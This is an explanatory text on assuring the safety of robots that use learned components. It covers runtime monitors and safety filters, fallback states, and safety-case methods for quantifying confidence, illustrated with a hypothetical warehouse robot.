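Certified Control gives this difficult work to the main controller, which has to justify each action with a certificate. To continue driving, it filters out the snow and submits laser points that show the road is clear. The scanner signs its data digitally, so the controller can select points but can't invent them. The monitor then checks that

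- every point is at least one stopping distance away;
- the points extend across the full width and height of the lane;
- the gaps between them are small enough.

An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked some beams, so the controller could not have found a complete set of points. The method works because checking such a set is much easier than finding one.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when there was enough space ahead. The researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. The remaining points had a gap where the cables were, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the researchers proved it correct by hand.

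The warehouse robot's planner could similarly submit laser points covering the aisle up to 2.8 m ahead. A kneeling worker would leave a gap in these points whether or not the detector recognised a person, so the safety argument would still depend on the scanner but no longer on the neural network. The monitor would treat a paper bag like a rock of the same size, and it might miss something tall but very thin. A software bug that produced a bad certificate would stop the robot unnecessarily, which is tolerable in an aisle but could be dangerous on a motorway.

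### Using measurements to test the proof

A monitor can also record how well the proof's assumptions hold. According to the proof, h cannot become negative while the robot is moving. Even if nobody was hurt, a single negative value in the log means that either an assumption was false or a sensor gave a wrong reading. The company can then check whether the brakes were weak, the decision was late or the person was running.

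The same records help turn the proof into a failure rate. Suppose the fleet's logs show braking below 2.5 m/s² in one stop out of 100,000, and that in one out of 1,000 of those cases the person keeps walking straight at the robot. At ten stops an hour, this would cause 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, half of the 2 × 10⁻⁷ left after hardware failures. The calculation assumes that the two events are independent, but they might not be, because the oil that weakens the braking can also make a worker slip and be unable to step aside.

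Uncertainty measures can trigger the fallback before anything goes wrong. If an ensemble's outputs disagree strongly in a dim aisle, the robot could slow to 1 m/s. The formula from the braking proof then requires only about 1.4 m instead of 2.8 m, so the robot can still stop in time if the detector first notices someone at half the distance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that uncertainty estimates are useful only if a later part of the system acts on them.

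### Two experiments with learned robot policies

Recent experiments have tested filters on robots with learned behaviour. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to sort blocks beside a person, take blocks from someone's hand and put a fork into a mouth. The scored feeding trials used a printed face. Their filter uses reachability analysis to predict where the arm and the person could be. If continuing would break a safety rule, the filter slows or stops the arm along its planned path.

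Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, used a control barrier filter to keep a robot arm away from an object such as a bottle while the arm followed written instructions. The filter protected the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracked the object with a camera.

| Experiment | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter |
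|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, real arm | 56% of the time | 0% | 79% | 80% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 66% of runs | 27% of runs | 63% | 61% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 runs | 3 of 16 runs | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The percentages measure different things. Römer and colleagues counted the time during which the arm broke a safety rule, for example by moving while it could have hit the person, so 56% does not mean it hit people that often. Agarwal counted any simulated run in which the object moved by more than a millimetre. If only actual contact counts, the figure fell from 54% to 13%.

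Römer and colleagues' impressive result comes with a proof, but the proof assumes limits on sensor errors and on how fast people move. They ran 30 trials for each combination of task and policy. Thirty runs without a violation are statistically compatible with violations in almost one run in ten, so the trials alone provide little evidence about rates as low as the warehouse company's target.

Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result because the real system breaks several of the theory's assumptions. For example, the camera only estimates the object's shape, and the object can move between updates. In one set of simulated runs, collisions fell from 22% to 18% when the filter received the object's exact shape and movement. Better perception would therefore reduce collisions but not eliminate them.

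Römer and colleagues also compared their filter with a control barrier function on the sorting task. The arm completed 80% of the tasks with the filter, which braked it along its path, but only 43% with the barrier function, which often pushed it into positions missing from its training data. Learned policies can cope badly with unfamiliar positions, so it seems better to slow the arm down than to steer it into them. This favours the warehouse robot's simple fallback of braking in a straight line.

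### Shared blind spots

The company's detector misses one encounter in 100,000. To meet the target, a monitor can miss at most one in 500 of the people the detector misses. A monitor that gets its distances from the same detector would miss all of them. Jackson and colleagues criticize the standard Simplex architecture for this reason, since it duplicates the controller but leaves the interpretation of sensor data outside the protected part.

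Some newer filters depend even more closely on the policy they supervise. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence it, to identify the object the robot is about to pick up, then removes that object from the list of obstacles. This is efficient, but if the policy mistakes a hazard for its target, the filter could at the same moment stop treating the hazard as an obstacle. Agarwal's system had a related problem in six of 624 simulated runs, where it guarded a different object because it had the wrong name for the hazard.

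Independent sensors improve safety filters. In tests of a walking humanoid, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) reports a collision rate of 80% for a filter that used only camera images, 30% for one that used only a laser scanner, and 20% for one that used both. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that received the true state of the scene preserved safety and task performance more reliably than those that relied on images.

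### False alarms and late interventions

People may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up.

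The right balance depends on the consequences of an unnecessary intervention. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. The warehouse robot is more like the lift, but managers under pressure to ship parcels might still disable a scanner that stops the robot for every stray box.

A filter can prevent a robot from doing useful work even without false alarms. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the object but didn't finish its task rose from 1.5% to 22% under one version of the filter. *VLPSA* (2026) describes robots that kept trying to pick up something the filter blocked them from touching.

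The opposite danger is that the intervention comes too late or not at all. When Agarwal's filter couldn't find a command that satisfied all its constraints, it executed the policy's original command, so it gave no protection in those situations. A product would need a verified fallback for this case. In simulation, *VLPSA* identifies another weakness. Its filter assumes that the arm moves at the commanded speed, but contact with an object can break that assumption, so the filter may be least reliable just after a collision begins.

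Two monitors can also require incompatible actions. An aircraft might have to avoid the ground and a no-fly zone at the same time. One design deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then enters the no-fly zone. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it would cost more to build and be harder to verify.

### Machines without a safe stop

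If a machine can't safely stop, its monitor needs another safe state to switch it to. A spacecraft can enter a safe orbit, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace until its fuel runs out.

A humanoid robot carrying a load needs what *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls a "minimum-risk transition". The robot might finish its step, plant both feet and lower the load before switching off its motors.

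Such a transition takes time and space. Suppose a humanoid carrying a crate at 1 m/s needs another 1.5 s and 0.8 m to reach a stable stance. A person walking towards it covers 2.4 m in that time, and a reaction time of 0.2 s adds about 0.5 m. The monitor would have to act when the person is 3.7 m away, compared with 1.4 m for the wheeled robot at the same speed. If someone stepped out from behind a shelf 2 m away, the humanoid might have no safe option.

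The fallback is also no longer simple. A balancing controller has to coordinate many joints and respond to a load that may shift, so it is much harder to verify than a brake. It might be easier to check each planned movement instead of the controller, but the robot would still need working motors, sensors and power to carry out the plan. If a knee motor fails while the humanoid is holding the crate, the failure may both trigger the fallback and prevent the robot from executing it. Designers would therefore have to plan for the least harmful fall, such as one away from the nearest person.

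## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The hypothetical warehouse company now has a proof about its braking controller, tests of its detector and a log of how its fleet behaves. It has to show how this evidence, taken together, supports its safety claim. Engineers do this in a safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 and UN Regulation No. 185 both require.

Britain introduced safety cases after a committee on workplace safety concluded in the 1970s that prescribing specific precautions had not worked. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the committee's reasons were that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and that many were out of date by the time they took effect. With a safety case, the operator has to identify the risks itself and explain why its precautions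 are adequate.

### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes GSN's six elements, shown here with invented examples.

| Element | Purpose | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The robot stops before it reaches a person |
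| Strategy | Explains how a goal divides into smaller ones | Argue separately about sensing and braking |
| Solution | Provides evidence | The braking proof |
| Context | Shows how to interpret a goal or strategy | Software version 7, dry floors |
| Assumption | States what must be true for the argument to work | People approach at 1.6 m/s or less |
| Justification | Explains why a choice is acceptable | Why the company chose 95% confidence |

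A diagram makes gaps easier to see, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is any good. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that engineers sometimes use GSN only to document decisions they have already made.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) summarises a stricter method, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0. Each step of the argument connects a claim to its subclaims, and may have a "sideclaim" that states when the step is valid. If the subclaims and the sideclaim are true, the claim must be true. Developers also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. They must answer each defeater, or show that it poses negligible risk and accept it as a residual doubt. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, which means that no credible new information would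 change the assessment.

A safety case uses evidence in two steps. The first claim states what the evidence is, such as "the fleet ran for 3.0 million hours and nobody recorded a dangerous failure". The second states what it means, such as "the failure rate is below one per million hours, with 95% confidence". Separating the claims helps because much of the doubt is about whether the second follows from the first. For instance, workers may have jumped out of a machine's way without reporting it, so dangerous failures could have gone unrecorded.

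### An application to self-driving cars

Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve applied Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network performs the whole driving task. They divide the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into requirements, testing and operation after release, and then into 15 stages of work. For each stage, they argue that the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation are suitable, and that someone has checked each one. This produces at least 150 subcases before anyone adds a doubt, so they use spreadsheets to manage them.

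In one of the three parts of the case described, the claim is that suitable people test the system, and the evidence is their CVs and a check of their qualifications and experience. This is useful evidence about the work, but not about how the car drives. The case is structured around the development process rather than the hazards on the road, which makes it hard to forget a stage of development, but a reviewer would still have to find where the case deals with, say, a child behind a parked van.

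### A short case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse company starts with this claim: "With software version 7, on dry floors, the robot's protection of people fails dangerously less than once per million hours, with 95% confidence." The robots have the neural-network detector and a separate laser scanner, and the fleet has completed its 3.0 million hours without a recorded failure. In this invented example, the company offers four pieces of evidence.

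| | Grade: level 3 of 4 for performance characterisation | Score: calibration error of 0.057 | Observed rate: no dangerous failures in 3.0 million hours | Proof: the robot stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim it supports** | The company has measured the detector systematically on its actual task | The detector's confidence is accurate enough to decide when to slow down early | Protection fails less than once per million hours, with 95% confidence | The robot is never moving when it touches someone it detected by 2.8 m |
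| **What it assumes** | The tests used the right task and the current detector | New detections resemble the 1,000 in the sample | Failures are independent, people notice them, and conditions stay the same | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s², decisions every 0.2 s, people no faster than 1.6 m/s |
| **What would refute it** | Tests on another task or version | A new sample with much larger errors | Several failures, or unreported near misses | A mistake in the proof, or code that differs from the model |
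| **Effect of a new detector** | Expires until the company repeats the tests | Needs recalculating | Old hours count only if the company can argue that stopping is no less reliable | None |
| **Effect of a new braking controller** | None | None | Same as for a new detector | Needs a new proof |
| **Conventional requirement** | IEC 61508 has no equivalent grade, so the failure rate and development methods stay open | Could support an argument about AI errors under ISO/PAS 8800, but leaves the failure rate open | Fits the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but leaves the development methods open | IEC 61508 recommends proof at SIL 2, but sensing and hardware failures stay open |

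Weak brakes would not refute the proof, but they would make it irrelevant to the robot in the aisle.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure they use is

log [P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)].

A robot with half the permitted failure rate has a 22% chance of completing 3.0 million hours without a failure, while one with twice the permitted rate has a 0.25% chance. The record is therefore about 90 times as likely from the better robot. A careful company could earn the level 3 grade with either robot, so the ratio for the grade is about 1 and its logarithm is about zero. The grade is therefore almost no evidence about the failure rate, though it still helps a reviewer decide whether to trust the company's tests. The calibration score matters even less here, since the company could delete the early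 slowing function and keep its claim.

The proof gives the company a reason to expect the robots to keep stopping in time, even in encounters unlike those in the fleet's record.

A reviewer adds a defeater: "The robots hardly ever worked in dim aisles." Dim aisles account for only 60,000 of the logged hours, which supports a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour there, 50 times the target. The company therefore restricts its claim to well-lit aisles, keeps the robots out of dim ones, and runs the fleet for nearly three more weeks to replace the lost hours.

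The company's estimates are also too high for SIL 2 when added together. It expects 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour from weak braking and another 10⁻⁷ from people whom both the detector and the scanner miss. Either figure fits within the 2 × 10⁻⁷ left after hardware failures, but together they use all of it. That brings the total to 10⁻⁶ per hour, and SIL 2 requires a lower rate. The company may be able to recover some of the allowance by adding an argument to the case that a broken camera is less dangerous on a robot that also has a scanner.

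### Why a proof does not make confidence equal to one

A theorem prover can make a mistake in the proof itself very unlikely. The other doubts about the real robot remain.

Suppose assessors are 99.9% sure of the prover, 98% sure that the code matches the model, 95% sure of the specification and 90% sure of the assumptions. If these judgements are independent, their confidence that the robot will stop in time is

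0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 84%.

A perfect prover would raise this figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Testing the brakes on the worst floors would help far more.

Even a small doubt about an argument can dominate the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R:

R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_not ok,

where P is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok the risk if it is, and R_not ok the risk if it isn't. Suppose the company is 99% sure of an argument that the scanner and detector together fail only 10⁻⁷ times per hour. If the argument is wrong and the scanner adds nothing, the detector alone fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The overall rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which already exceeds the target, and over 90% of it comes from the 1% doubt. Ignoring hardware failures, the company would need to be at least 99.1% sure of its argument.

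It could also make a weaker claim with more confidence, an option that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses. The same 3.0 million hours that give 95% confidence in "fewer than one failure per million hours" give 99.8% confidence in "fewer than two", but the weaker claim does not meet the target.

### Calculating confidence in the whole argument

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate one confidence figure for an entire safety case. The simplest method multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims. If a case depends on all of its 150 independent subclaims, and each is 99% certain, the overall confidence is only 22%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes this problem in a case about AI and cyber misuse, where confidence could fall towards zero as the argument grew to a realistic size.

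A Bayesian network is more flexible. Assessors assign a probability to each piece of evidence and specify how belief in each claim depends on the claims below it. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version in which each false subclaim lowers belief in the main claim by a chosen amount. A setting called leakage covers the doubt that remains even if all the subclaims are true. A network can also represent shared causes, such as a badly mounted camera that could spoil both the detector test and the distance measurements. However, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a diagram of the argument doesn't show such connections, so a person has to add them.

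Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. In one common form, belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. An untested scanner would get 0, 0 and 1, while one that had failed most of its tests might get 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An ordinary probability might be low in both cases, so it would not show that the first scanner needs testing and the second needs replacing. Related methods use subjective logic, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses it to update confidence while a system is running.

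Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidence everywhere. In their newer method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several subclaims:

- If two kinds of evidence address the same concerns independently, assessors multiply the doubts. Testing at 95% and code analysis at 90% leave a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.
- If the subclaims cover separate hazards, assessors take an average weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.
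- If one piece of evidence only repeats part of another, it adds nothing, and assessors keep the higher confidence.

They then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. In the first example, 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are sufficiently independent reduces the total to 89.5%. But adding a second analysis should not lower confidence below the 95% that testing alone gave, because the company still has its tests even if the two kinds of evidence overlap. The multiplication is too pessimistic in this case, and assessors would do better to fall back on the 95%.

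### Counterexamples and replies

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, reviewed 12 techniques for calculating confidence and found implausible results for nine of them.

One example has 21 hazards. With good evidence about all of them, a Dempster–Shafer method gave the claim of safety a support of 0.80 out of 1. Replacing the evidence about one hazard with evidence that pointed strongly towards danger lowered the support only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. Relabelling 19 of the hazards as a single hazard then lowered the support to 0.08, even though the system and what anyone knew about it had not changed.

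In another example, a Bayesian network gave 89.5% confidence in a system's safety when assessors were 85% sure that its list of hazards was complete. When they were only 0.1% sure, the result was still 86.4%. A third technique used a questionnaire about who had compiled and checked the list of hazards. Two incompetent engineers could get top marks if they worked separately and records showed they had attended the right workshops.

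Graydon and Holloway object that nobody had shown that the techniques give trustworthy answers in practice, though they don't claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. The only empirical support they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They suggest testing whether different assessors get similar figures, whether different acceptable arguments about the same system give similar figures, and whether systems assigned higher confidence have fewer accidents.

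Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have accepted the argument's logic and dealt with the defeaters. Evidence of an uncontrolled hazard would then stop the assessment before anyone could offset it by averaging. Their formula also lowers confidence appropriately when assessors doubt the list of hazards. It gives 76.5% confidence in safety if assessors are 85% sure of the list, and 0.09% if they are 0.1% sure.

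They are less convincing when they dismiss the problem of dividing hazards as contrived. If one claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, the plain average is 72.5%. Dividing the first into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Their weighted average avoids this if the ten parts share the original claim's weight, but somebody still has to decide how much of the risk each hazard represents.

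The reply about logic is good, but it relies heavily on a yes-or-no judgement about whether each subclaim is true. It also doesn't answer the demand for empirical evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby see the figures as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help. The warehouse company could reasonably use them to choose between a brake test and more images of kneeling workers, but it should not release a robot on the basis of a calculated figure of 95%.

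### How much work the calculations take

Diemert and Weber estimated the work for a safety case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, roughly the size of several published cases. They compared a Bayesian network, a Dempster–Shafer method and their own method, Certus, in which assessors choose from nine verbal levels of belief.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
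|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

The average case assumes that software supplies sensible default settings for four out of five steps. The decision counts follow from the methods' rules, but the hours depend on times that Diemert and Weber say they chose by intuition. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about the reasoning. In the first and second rows, judging the evidence takes about 11 of the hours, and it would take 132 hours if each judgement took an hour. Five minutes is enough to check whether someone signed a document, but not to assess the braking proof or 2.5 years of fleet records. Diemert works for a company that sells software for safety cases.

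### Tools that connect formal results to the case

Two recent projects try to keep safety cases up to date by having software insert verification results into the argument.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* demonstrates a plugin on an invented scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down if radiation passes one threshold and halts if it passes a higher one. When an engineer saves changes to a properties file, the plugin reruns the probabilistic model checker PRISM and rebuilds the corresponding part of the GSN argument. Engineers must still link the results of a second model checker by hand. The proposal also includes monitors that would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions failed during operation, but so far the team has built only the design stage.

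One of the published properties shows why people still need to read the formulas. According to its description, warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower mode. The formula requires only that the robot be in that mode at least once while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored one warning and obeyed the next could satisfy it.

Yan and colleagues automate more of the process. An engineer enters each requirement into a template, which takes 5 to 10 minutes. Software then writes the formal check, a model checker or theorem prover runs it, and the software puts the result beside the matching claim. They tried this on four small examples: a mail robot, the voltage controller of a painting robot, the safety system of an underwater vehicle and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. Excluding verification, the automated steps took less than 0.7 seconds for each example.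 They have not yet tried it on industrial-scale models.

For the mail robot, PRISM examined 643,972 states and confirmed that the probability of running out of power at any particular office was below 0.5. This requirement is weak, because a robot that was certain to run out of power somewhere would still pass if the chance was one in eight at each of the eight offices. The tool can link the evidence to the claim, but someone has to decide whether the claim is worth making.

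The continuous assurance proposal would label each claim valid, invalid or uncertain after an update, and estimate the cost of replacing its evidence. If the warehouse company installed a new detector as version 8, the braking proof would still be valid, the grade and the calibration score would be invalid, and the fleet's record would be uncertain.

### Checks for a reviewer

The quickest check is to compare version numbers. Every piece of evidence should list the software, settings and hardware it came from, and these should match the robots in the warehouse. A proof about version 6 of the braking controller doesn't cover version 7 unless someone has shown that the relevant code is identical.

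Next, the reviewer should compare the conditions in the evidence with those in the claim. Waymo's record on city streets, for example, was not evidence about freeways. If the warehouse robots spent 40% of their 3.0 million hours in empty aisles at night, only 1.8 million hours are evidence about protecting people. The 95% limit for the hours when people are present rises to about 1.7 failures per million hours, which is above the target.

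Dependent evidence is harder to spot. Suppose two reports each give 90% confidence that the detector works. If they are independent, multiplying the two 10% doubts leaves 1%, so the combined confidence is 99%. If both used the same recordings, the combined confidence may still be 90%. Different methods can also share a mistake. If the person labelling the images overlooked a worker in dark overalls, neither the accuracy test nor the calibration score would count the detector's failure to see that worker as an error. The reviewer should look for a single mistake that could invalidate both results.

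Finally, the company needs a way to find out when each assumption stops being true, and a person who will act on the warning. For the braking proof, it can use the robots' logs. But if the scanner and the detector both miss someone, neither leaves a record, so the company would need another source, such as ceiling cameras or reports from workers who had to jump out of the way.
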